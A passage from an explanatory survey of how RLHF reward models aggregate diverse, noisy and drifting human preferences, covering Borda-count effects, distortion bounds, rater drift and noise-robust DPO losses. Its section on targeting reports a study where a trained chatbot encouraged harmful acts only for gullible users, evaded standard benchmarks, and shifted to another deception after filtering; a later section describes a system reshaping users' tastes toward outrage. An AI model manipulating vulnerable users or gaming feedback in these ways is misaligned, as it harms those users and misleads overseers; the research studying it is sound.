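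The error shrinks if users' choices are noisy in a way that reflects how strongly they feel, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, high-income users, who care only a little, pick the grant answer 27% of the time, while low-income users almost always pick it. The grant answer then wins 42% of comparisons, and the learned gap is −0.34. If high-income users lost only 0.1 instead of 1, the grant answer would win 58% and the learned gap would be positive.

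With more than two answers, the fit depends on how often each answer wins overall. At the best Bradley–Terry fit, every answer a satisfies:

sum over other answers c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over c of the share of raters who prefer a to c

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts, and the right side is the number recorded in the data. Predicted wins rise with an answer's reward, so an answer with more recorded wins must get a higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned rewards rank answers by their average win rate, called the Borda count after an 18th-century voting rule.

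The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real reward models are trained on few comparisons and have to generalise across prompts, which makes it harder to tell which voting rule they apply. DPO has the same problem, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), because making the reward implicit does not settle whose preferences count.

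Ranking by Borda count can go against both the average benefit and the majority. In this example, 60% of raters belong to group 1 and 40% to group 2:

| Answer | Benefit to group 1 | Benefit to group 2 | Average benefit | Comparisons won | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 3.0 | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% | 0 |

Answer A has the highest average benefit, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. The reward model still ranks B first, because everyone prefers B to C while 40% of raters put A last. If the developer left C out of the comparisons, A would come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known faults of Borda-like training, which can rank another answer above one that wins every head-to-head comparison.

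For ordinary distributions such as the normal, the learned ranking matches average benefit if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The match fails in the grant example because raters' opinions vary far more about an answer that mentions the grant than about one that doesn't.

Comparisons alone cannot always show which answer has the higher average benefit. Suppose instead that 80% of users lose 10 from reading about the grant and 20% gain 1. The average is now −7.8, but if people always pick what suits them, the grant answer still wins 20% of comparisons. The two populations produce identical data, so any method that ranks the answers correctly for one ranks them wrongly for the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every deterministic method fails for some population, even with unlimited comparisons.

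An answer's Borda count can also be calculated by averaging the percentile at which each rater places it. A rater's first choice therefore counts the same whether it benefits them a lot or a little. This disadvantages low-income students here, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme wishes, which could be an advantage.

Raters may gain by misreporting their preferences. In the table above, group 1 can make A win by pretending to prefer C to B. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but C now wins 50% and B only 40%. To do this deliberately, raters need to know something about what the others want.

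### Predicting a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and fits them to comparisons with:

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second, categorical version assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of scores. The standard deviation is meant to capture hidden context, so it need not shrink as data accumulates. To measure the effect of hidden context across a whole dataset, the researchers use:

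r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within answers)

One test of the method used HH-RLHF, in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Pooling the two hides which question the rater was answering. The model detected the conflict without being given any information about it, as r² was lower on the pooled data than on either half. For the version with a mean and standard deviation, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the pooled data. For the categorical version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

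The researchers then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions in the table score an answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted range:

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
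|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without a penalty for answers with uncertain scores, both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did, so the improvement came from the penalty. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only how the reward models ranked answers and did not train policies with those models.

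A cautious reward does not help every minority either. If leaving out the grant counts as zero for everyone, mentioning it risks a loss of 1, so the reward would favor leaving it out.

The method did less well when Zhang and colleagues tried it on real disagreement between raters. The version with a mean and standard deviation predicted preferences with only 53% accuracy on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with 65% to 68% for Bradley–Terry models. A version that Zhang and colleagues also trained on ties and on the strength of each preference matched the Bradley–Terry models' accuracy. It distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones better than chance, but only 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2.

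### Training on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, studied how the choice of raters and the method of combining their ratings affect a trained policy. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to prompts related to gender. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, on five-point scales. That gave 27,375 ratings, with about three raters per response. On average across the five qualities, raters disagreed on 85.3% of the responses.

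Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, Black raters had 44% higher odds than white raters of giving a higher rating, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. But people within each group also disagreed widely about toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44), so a person's group is a poor guide to how they would rate.

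Ali and colleagues trained seven uncensored models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. The effects below are averages across the seven models. Except in the comparisons between rater groups, they show the change from the untrained model:

| What varied | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rater group | Women compared with men | Toxicity 0.035 lower |
| | Liberals compared with conservatives | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
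| | White compared with Black raters | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher |
| Rating scale | Five options | Toxicity down 0.242 |
| | Three options | Toxicity down 0.225 |
| | Two options | Toxicity down 0.198 |
| Aggregation | All ratings kept | Toxicity down 0.242 |
| | Average rating | Toxicity down 0.229 |
| | Majority vote | Toxicity down 0.158 |
| | One rater's rating | Toxicity down 0.146 |
| | Unanimous responses only | Toxicity down 0.039 |
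| Algorithm, trained on both qualities | DPO | Toxicity down 0.159, emotional awareness up 0.084 |
| | GRPO | Toxicity down 0.020, emotional awareness up 0.029 |

The group comparisons used equal numbers of ratings, so the raters' judgements affected the policies. But GPT-4o-mini applied a single standard that may be closer to some groups' views than to others', so the comparisons do not show that one group's ratings produced a better policy.

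The advantage of finer scales is also hard to interpret. All raters used a five-point scale, and the researchers merged options afterwards to create the coarser scales. For the two-option version, they dropped neutral ratings, so it had less data as well as less detail.

The small dataset could explain much of the poor result for unanimous responses. If raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, only about 260 of the 1,761 were left. The loss may have been even greater for DPO, which needs pairs of a better and a worse response. If both had to be rated unanimously, and unanimity on one was independent of unanimity on the other, only about 2% of the original pairs would remain. Ali and colleagues did not train on an equally small random sample, so their result does not show that unanimous ratings are worse in themselves.

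Size does not explain the other differences so easily. Averaging, majority voting and keeping one rater's rating all leave one label per response, yet averaging did clearly better than the other two. With about three raters and five options, raters often all chose differently, and the researchers broke these ties at random. In those cases, majority voting amounts to picking one rater, which may be why it did little better than keeping one rater's rating.

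Ali and colleagues found that keeping all ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, and they conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings, which removes disagreement from the labels, worked about as well as keeping them all. The gain could therefore come entirely from reducing random error rather than from preserving minority views.

DPO's large advantage over GRPO may not carry over to other setups. GRPO needs rewards for new responses, but people had rated only existing ones, so the result may depend on how the researchers assigned those rewards. DPO also reduced toxicity less when trained on pooled ratings of both qualities (0.159) than when trained on toxicity ratings alone (0.243).

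### How much average benefit training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly training on pooled comparisons can serve users on average. In their model, each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each output, and prefers x to y with probability σ(k × (benefit of x − benefit of y)). A larger k means more consistent choices. To define a training method's distortion, they divide the highest average benefit any permitted policy could give by the average benefit of the policy the method produces, and take the largest value of this ratio over all populations. A distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, users get on average a third of the benefit they could have had.

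If each user makes one comparison, then even with unlimited users and many possible outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

D = (k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

At k = 5, D is about 2.5. Suppose, for example, that 20% of users get a benefit of 1 from output A and nothing from any other output, while the remaining 80% get 0.1 from every output except A. At k = 5, raters choose A over any other output about half the time, and the other outputs also tie with one another. The comparisons therefore give no reason to choose A, although its average benefit is 0.20, which is 2.5 times the 0.08 of every other output. Collecting many comparisons from each identified user could solve this by revealing how strongly that user feels.

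Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at most D², or about 6.4 at k = 5. With a KL limit, its worst-case distortion grows exponentially with k. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve a popular output that the reference policy almost never produces. The reward model learns about two other outputs mainly from how often they beat the popular one, so it can rank those two in the wrong order. The KL limit then restricts the policy to those two outputs. The same bounds apply to DPO.

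Nash learning from human feedback avoids this failure by using win rates directly instead of fitting a single reward. The method searches for a policy whose outputs win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy within the KL limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds D, the best possible guarantee.

These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. The exponential example also depends on raters comparing outputs very different from those of the reference policy. It is an open question whether RLHF can do as badly when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself.

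### Policies that single out a few users

A policy that can tell users apart can adapt to each of them instead of settling on one compromise, but it can also exploit users who reward harmful answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but 2% were "gameable" and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The user descriptions included hints that the gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

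The trained policy encouraged harmful behaviour in the gameable users and behaved appropriately with everyone else. In further tests, it did so even when those users were not described as gullible.

Being rare does little to protect gameable users. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and every user gives +1 to the kind of answer they like and −1 to the other kind. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.96, and adapting to each user earns 1. Adapting raises the average by only 0.04, but for a gameable user the difference between the two answers is 2. If the policy can recognise these users, training can change its answers to them without affecting its answers to anyone else.

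When 2% of users were gameable, the trained policy scored about the same as the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests did not detect the problem. Adding ordinary safety data during training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in a test where a booking tool failed, the policy trained on the filtered data stopped falsely claiming that the booking had succeeded and instead used another form of deception, discouraging the user from booking at all.

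Language models played all the users, so these experiments cannot show how many real people would reward such answers. Paid raters are also harder to target because the policy's input usually contains no information about who will rate its output. They become easier to target when they write their own prompts and reveal something about themselves.

### Choosing whose preferences count

A developer has to decide what the reward should represent, and more accurate ratings cannot make that decision. The grant example gives three possible policies:

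| Policy | Effect on the 80% | Effect on the 20% | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mention the grant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always mention it | −1 | +10 | 1.2 |
| Mention it only to low-income students | 0 | +10 | 2.0 |

If the policy has to treat everyone alike, maximising average benefit means always mentioning the grant. Gölz and colleagues call a high average a minimal requirement for serving people with diverse preferences. But maximising the average requires knowing how strongly people feel, on a comparable scale, and gives them a reason to exaggerate. A good average can also hide harm to one group, which is why *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) looks for separate guarantees for each group.

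Following the majority means never mentioning the grant. Majority rule needs only comparisons, and it stops a few people with extreme preferences from deciding the outcome. But a minority can lose on every question, however much is at stake for it. A developer who wants majority rule also can't rely on the usual reward model, which ranks by Borda count. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) offers loss functions that correspond to other voting rules, so the developer can choose which rule to use.

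A rule that protects the worst-off group can favour either policy, depending on what the developer measures. If the developer measures changes in welfare relative to never mentioning the grant, always mentioning it leaves high-income students worse off by 1, so the rule favours never mentioning it. The result can reverse if the developer measures each group's total welfare. If high-income students have a total of 80 and low-income students 20 without the grant information, and mentioning the grant changes these to 79 and 30, the rule favours mentioning it. The developer also has to decide which groups count, and a very small group can determine the policy for everyone.

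Personalisation gives the best result in the table because each student gets the answer that suits them. Some evidence suggests it can also work at the level of countries. *PLURAL* (Agarwal et al., 2026) reports that evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged responses from models trained on national survey data to be more representative of their country's values. But a national profile still averages over people who disagree.

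Finer personalisation needs more varied training data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the responses of 21 language models. Raters can't express those differences if the answers they compare are all alike.

Personalisation also requires information about each user, and such information let the policy in the experiments by Williams and colleagues target the gameable 2% of users. And some answers affect people other than the user. Someone who asks for help deceiving a relative may be delighted with the answer, but the relative does not get to rate it.

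## Ratings that change over time

Developers have to decide when to measure preferences as well as whose to measure. Large preference datasets can take months to collect, and ratings can drift in that time as raters tire, gain experience, leave or change their minds. The cause of the drift matters because a policy should usually follow a real change in what people want and ignore one caused only by tiredness.

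### Tiredness and moving standards

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students as they labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement between them (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, while the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. The researchers interpret this as a sign that two of the students were labelling without paying much attention.

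But run length is weak evidence of autopilot. If tweets arrived in random order in the proportions of the final dataset (43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive), careful labelling would produce runs of the same label averaging 1.6 tweets. In a batch with 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive tweets, the average would be 1.85.

Rushing does not explain the lower agreement well either. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. Agreement varied much more with the time between the students' labels. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 for the 2,148 tweets whose first and last labels were more than a day apart. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may have been working side by side, which would make their labels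 less independent. Later batches also coincided with coursework deadlines. The main batches took about ten weeks, so the study cannot isolate fatigue within a single session.

Experience can also shift a careful rater's standard. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two of its authors judged whether 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers were annoying. In each of two batches, each annotator saw 40 early items again later under new identifiers. One annotator gave 76% of these repeats the same label as before and the other 84%, and few repeats changed to or from "annoying".

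The first annotator reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, and found 11.5% of uses from 2026 papers annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a later set of 180. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. But the other annotator's rate fell from 8.3% to 5.0%.

### Turnover in the rater pool

A change in the pool of raters can shift ratings even if no rater's judgments change, as Zhang and Esposito's job-interview data showed. Suppose half of a pool picks answer A 80% of the time and the other half picks it 40% of the time, for an overall rate of 60%. If the second half leaves, the rate rises to 80%.

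Long studies lose many participants. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Of the 1,227 people who passed every attention check, 404 completed at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five. A developer who compared everyone's first session with the final session would be comparing the whole group with the roughly one-ninth who stayed. Paid raters may stay longer than survey participants, but they also leave, and developers hire new ones as projects grow.

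### Raters who respond to the current policy

People may praise a mediocre action from a poor learner and criticise the same action from a good one. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with online workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. The dog behaved badly, acceptably or well in the first two rounds, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable but slow route. Participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50:

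| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average rating of the same final step |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Only the group that had seen bad behaviour differed significantly from the others. The description of the experiment omits the number of participants, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people rate an action's advantage, meaning its value minus the value they expect from the current policy. Suppose three actions have values of 1, 2 and 3. If the policy nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 2 − 1 = +1. Once the policy has learned the best action, that advantage falls to about 2 − 3 = −1. The experiment only partly fits this account. People gave −18.3 to a dog that kept behaving acceptably, when the account predicts a rating of about zero.

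Ratings of this kind are harmless if training uses them immediately, since updates already depend on how far an output exceeds expectations. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that a policy trained directly on such feedback converges to a local optimum. Storing the ratings and fitting one reward model to all of them is riskier. Suppose the middle action receives 80 early ratings of +1 and 20 late ratings of −1, for an average of 0.6. The best action is rare at first, so it receives 10 early ratings of +2 and 90 late ratings of 0, for an average of 0.2. The reward model then ranks the middle action above the best one, even though every rater always knew which was better.

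### Changes in what people want

Some drift reflects a real change of mind. In the kidney study, participants made 60 choices per session, six of which recurred twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to a repeated choice between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice, and more often on difficult ones.

Random slips could produce all of those changes, so Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The 153 least stable participants provide stronger evidence that the changes weren't only random slips. In three of four cases, a model trained on one of their sessions made more errors on their later choices as time passed. Slips at a constant rate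 would make a model less accurate from the start, but its accuracy wouldn't keep falling. Increasing carelessness could still explain part of the trend.

Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer patient features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or found a way to save effort, but their choices look the same either way.

### The rater-state hypothesis

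*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes another possible cause of drift. Raters who work under sustained strain, or who read distressing material for long periods, might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Raters with the same employer and schedule could develop this preference at the same time.

Even a modest shift in ratings could matter. Suppose a fifth of ratings come from people under strain, who pick the more validating answer 65% of the time, while others pick it 50%. The pooled rate is 53%, which gives a learned reward gap of 0.12. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the trained policy's odds of giving the validating answer by 3.3.

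These numbers are only illustrative, and the paper reports no measurement of the effect. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers. It proposes five tests:

- Raters' preference for validating answers should grow with their exposure to distressing content.
- Trained models should show the pattern most clearly on prompts about distress or loneliness, and hardly at all on neutral questions.
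- Models trained with different groups of raters should differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models should spend more of an answer on validation before offering a way forward.
- On prompts that call for either refusal or emotional support, affected models should lean towards support.

The first test needs companies' internal records. A company might make its model warmer on purpose, so a positive result on the other tests would not prove that strain was the cause. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for the topic, the model version and the rating instructions.

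### What a static model learns from drifting data

Suppose 70% of comparisons date from when 90% of raters preferred answer A, and 30% date from after a change, when only 10% do. The pooled rate is:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

A model that ignores time learns a reward gap of 0.66 in favour of answer A, although current raters' preferences imply a gap of 2.20 against it. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, the trained policy gives A 66% of the time, rather than the 10% that current preferences imply.

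The usual accuracy check, which tests the model on a random sample held back from the whole dataset, can hide the problem. The model's preference for A matches 66% of the held-back picks, the best that any model that isn't given dates could do, but only 10% of new picks. Holding back the most recent comparisons instead would expose the error.

In this example, the model switches to B once the new comparisons outnumber the old ones. The switch takes longer when the new preference is weaker. If 40% of current raters still preferred A, the new comparisons would have to make up more than 80% of the data before the model ranked B first.

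### When drift averages out

If a rater becomes stricter towards all outputs equally, the change cancels out when the rater compares two outputs, just as constant severity does. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) uses this property to learn from people who score an agent's behaviour as they watch. It converts the scores into comparisons only within windows of ten consecutive scores, about five seconds, assuming that a person's standard stays roughly constant for that long.

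Scores from different times can also be safe to combine if raters see the outputs in random order. Zamaraeva and colleagues shuffled papers from 2019 and 2026 together, so an annotator who grew more irritable would have become harsher on papers from both years. If the annotator had read all the 2019 papers first, the same irritation would have looked like a difference between the two years' papers.

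Raters' temporary moods add noise that averages out over many ratings if the effects of those moods are independent and centred on a stable preference. The effects no longer cancel out when one mood becomes more common among raters than among users. For example, raters who work only on busy weekdays may prefer short answers that they would find too brief on a Sunday.

A lasting change in which answer people prefer does not average out. The pooled data then mix past and present preferences, and the mixture may match nobody's current view.

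### Giving recent comparisons more weight

Non-stationary DPO, the method that Son and colleagues propose, combines their time-dependent Bradley–Terry model with a discounted loss. The goal is to learn the reward at the current time T. Each comparison contributes the ordinary DPO loss, multiplied by a weight that shrinks with age:

total loss = sum over comparisons of γ^(T − t − 1) × DPO loss

At γ = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At γ = 0.95, a comparison 14 time steps older than the latest counts about half as much.

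A smaller γ removes more outdated preferences but also leaves less data to learn from. Suppose the earlier example covers 100 equal time steps, with the change after step 70. The last column below shows how many equally weighted steps would give an equally precise estimate:

| γ | Learned rate for A (current rate 10%) | Effective steps of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 100 |
| 0.99 | 57% | 92 |
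| 0.95 | 27% | 39 |
| 0.9 | 13% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 3 |

Son and colleagues derive a bound on regret, which is how much less current reward the trained policy earns on average than the best policy for current preferences. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bound has this form:

regret ≤ d × √B × n^(−1/4)

Here n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of parameters in a simplified policy, and B limits the total distance the best parameters move over the period. The proof also requires enough data at every time step and a reference policy that produces a wide enough range of answers. With B fixed, halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with about four times for standard methods when preferences are stable. If preferences keep moving at a steady rate while data accumulate, B grows in proportion to n and the bound gets worse, so the guarantee is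 useful only if drift slows down.

The bound uses γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), which is about 0.94 for one of the researchers' simulations, where eight parameters gradually changed over 100 steps. The exact value hardly mattered there, since accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97.

Experiments with Llama-2-7B compared ordinary DPO with non-stationary DPO, which discounts older preferences, on three datasets with artificial drift. Accuracy was the share of new pairs that the policy's implied reward ranked correctly by the latest preferences. When survey opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, non-stationary DPO scored above 60% and ordinary DPO about 55%. Adding the date to each prompt did not meaningfully help ordinary DPO. When the labels switched suddenly from one reward model to another, non-stationary DPO improved accuracy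 by up to 20 percentage points. The gain was largest when most preferences had changed and the change was recent. When 70% or fewer of the preferences had changed, the two methods did about equally well. In a gradual move from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, non-stationary DPO improved accuracy by more than 10 points.

All of this drift was simulated. For the sudden switch from helpfulness to safety, the researchers also set γ with a formula that used the date of the change, which a developer would not normally know. *PEARL* (2026), a method for cases where only some users' preferences change, also relies on simulated drift. In one test, preferences changed for three rounds of training and then stayed fixed. By the tenth round, *PEARL*'s average reward was 3.6 points higher than a simpler method's. The paper excludes endless drift as unrealistic. That assumption would help with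 the regret bound, but it needs evidence from real users.

The kidney study has real dates, and its rising errors suggest that newer choices are sometimes more informative. But Keswani and colleagues did not test discounting older choices, and two weeks is a short time for moral views to change.

Discounting older ratings can also do harm if the drift comes from fatigue. In the Setswana project, it would have given the most weight to the last batch, where agreement was lowest. A developer therefore needs to know why ratings changed before trusting the newest ones.

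### Separating drift from changes in the policy

Developers often update the policy between rounds of rating, so the outputs change at the same time as the raters. Suppose the average score is 3.4 in January and 3.5 in June. From these averages alone, developers can't tell whether the new policy is slightly better, or much better but rated more strictly.

Developers can separate changes in the raters from changes in the policy by having raters score some old outputs again. Suppose a developer mixes a fixed set of January outputs, unmarked, into the June task. If the average score of those outputs falls from 3.4 to 3.1, the raters have become stricter by 0.3, so a policy whose average score rose by 0.1 has improved by about 0.4. If the difference between two scores for the same output has a standard deviation of 0.8, using 64 repeated outputs gives a standard error of 0.1 for the estimated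 shift. Models of rater severity also need repeated items to link one round to the next.

Repeated comparisons can distinguish drift from random slips. Repeats in PRISM showed that people often contradict themselves, but checking for drift also requires looking at the direction of the changes. Suppose raters change 20 of 100 repeated picks. If 10 changes go from the shorter answer to the longer one and 10 go the other way, random slips could explain them. If 18 go towards the longer answer, chance is a very unlikely explanation (p < 0.001).

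Repeats also help identify the source of the drift. If returning raters score the old outputs as before and new raters score them lower, the drift comes from turnover. Repeating some items within a session and others weeks later, as the kidney study did, helps separate short-term fatigue from longer changes.

The method assumes raters' standards shift equally for old and new outputs. That assumption could fail if raters have grown tired of a habit that only the new policy has, such as ending every answer with a question, because the January outputs wouldn't show it. Raters may also remember distinctive items. And if they judge an answer against what they expect from the current policy, old outputs may look worse simply because newer ones are better. The repeats would detect that shift, but not whether people's underlying preferences had changed.

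### Preferences that the AI changes

An AI system can itself change what its users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out several possible goals for a system whose users' preferences change. The choice of goal can change which policy is best.

Suppose a news assistant can provide careful reports or outrage for 12 months. At first, the user gets a monthly benefit of 1 from careful reports and 0.2 from outrage. After three months of outrage, the user's tastes change, and the benefits become 0.5 and 2. Careful reports leave the user's tastes as they were. The total benefit depends on which preferences the developer uses to judge it:

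| Preferences used as the standard | Careful reports | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at the start | 12 | 2.4 |
| Those the user has in each month | 12 | 18.6 |
| Those the user has after the change | 6 | 24 |

A policy that maximises each month's satisfaction learns to change the user's tastes, although the user would have objected at the start. Giving old ratings less weight would reinforce this result, because it treats the changed tastes as the ones to satisfy.

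Judging by the initial preferences removes the incentive, but it also ignores everything people learn. A student who comes to enjoy difficult mathematics would keep getting easy problems. Son and colleagues treat present preferences as the most important, but acknowledge that a policy trained on them will serve future users according to past preferences. Keswani and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on why people changed, so that a system follows changes that come from reflection and ignores those that come from fatigue. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual training, similarly concludes that older values may be commitments worth keeping, so a developer has to decide which to preserve, which to update and which to apply only in some contexts.

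Choices alone do not reveal those reasons, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people to explain their decisions. To measure the system's influence, a developer could randomly assign some people to go without it for a few months and then give everyone the same comparisons. A difference between the groups would show that the system had changed people's preferences, but not whether the change was good for them, since the student who had learned to enjoy difficult mathematics and the reader who had learned to want outrage would both differ from the group that went without it.

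## Corrections and the errors they can repair

Developers can use repeated items and comparison groups to find out what is wrong with a set of ratings. To correct the ratings, they must also assume which ones are wrong, and if that assumption is false, the correction can do more harm than the original errors.

### Losses that assume a flip rate

The simplest assumption is that slips reverse every pick with the same probability e. Label smoothing, which Qu and colleagues call cDPO, then mixes the ordinary DPO loss on the recorded pick with the loss on the reversed pick:

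(1 − e) × loss(recorded) + e × loss(reversed)

Robust DPO, or rDPO, subtracts the second loss and rescales:

[(1 − e) × loss(recorded) − e × loss(reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

At e = 0.2, smoothing gives the loss for the recorded preference a weight of 0.8 and the loss for the reverse preference a weight of 0.2, while robust DPO gives them weights of 1.33 and −0.33. The negative weight cancels the flips on average. If raters meant to pick A, A is recorded as the choice in 80% of cases and B in 20%. The loss for A then has a total weight of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and the loss for B has a weight of 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0, as with clean labels.

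Smoothing has the opposite effect. The flips have already pulled the recorded win rates towards 50%, and smoothing pulls them further. With unlimited data and slips that reverse 20% of picks, the learned reward gaps are:

| True gap | Ordinary DPO | Smoothing, e = 0.2 | Robust, e = 0.1 | Robust, e = 0.2 | Robust, e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 1.30 | 2 | 3.10 |
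| 4 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 1.83 | 4 | No limit |

If the developer sets e too low, robust DPO corrects only part of the shrinkage. Setting it too high is more dangerous. Robust DPO fits a win rate of (q − e)/(1 − 2e), where q is the recorded rate, and this exceeds 1 when e is larger than the share of picks for the losing answer. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap grows until training ends. For a true gap of 4, even e = 0.22 is too high.

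Smoothing is more useful when each pair has only one label, as in most datasets. A flexible policy can memorise such labels. If the policy's implied reward gives the recorded pick probability p, ordinary DPO pushes the gap between the two answers wider in proportion to 1 − p, so it never stops widening it. Smoothing at e = 0.2 pushes in proportion to 0.8 − p, so it narrows the gap once p passes 0.8. At the same e, robust DPO pushes in proportion to 1.33 − p, which would widen the gap even if p reached 1. Robust DPO therefore makes individual flipped labels easier to memorise, although it removes their average effect.

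Qu and colleagues compared these losses with ordinary DPO by training Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF dialogues with injected flips. GPT-5.1 judged the answers to 800 prompts per task. The table shows wins minus losses against ordinary DPO, in percentage points:

| Injected flips | Smoothing, summaries | Robust, summaries | Smoothing, dialogue | Robust, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
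| 20% | −22 | +33 | −21 | +25 |
| 30% | −24 | +41 | −21 | +33 |
| 40% | −15 | +41 | −9 | +22 |

These results fit the theory, but the injected flips were uniform, as both losses assume. They were also added to human labels that already contained errors. If a quarter of those labels were wrong, randomly flipping 20% of all the labels would raise the error rate to 35%.

For real ratings, the developer has to estimate e, and the estimate depends on what counts as an error. In the earlier example, two raters agree on 73% of pairs and repeat their own picks 90% of the time. Treating all their disagreement as error gives e = 0.16, while counting only self-contradiction gives e = 0.05. With the higher figure, robust DPO would correct for sincere differences of opinion as if they were errors.

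Subtraction strengthens the recorded majority, whatever produced it. At e = 0.2, it shrinks a 27% minority to 12%. If a shared bias leads raters to pick the flattering answer 62% of the time, robust DPO fits a rate of 70%. An outdated preference that wins 66% of pooled comparisons is fitted at 77%.

### Methods that look for bad labels

Instead of assuming one error rate for every pair, a developer can look for individual labels that contradict the rest of the data. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume that such labels are rare. Their method, R3M, gives comparison i its own allowance δᵢ:

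P(winner beats loser) = σ( r(winner) − r(loser) + δᵢ )

Training fits the reward model and the allowances together, with a cost of λ × |δᵢ| that keeps most allowances at zero. For a given reward model, the best allowance is:

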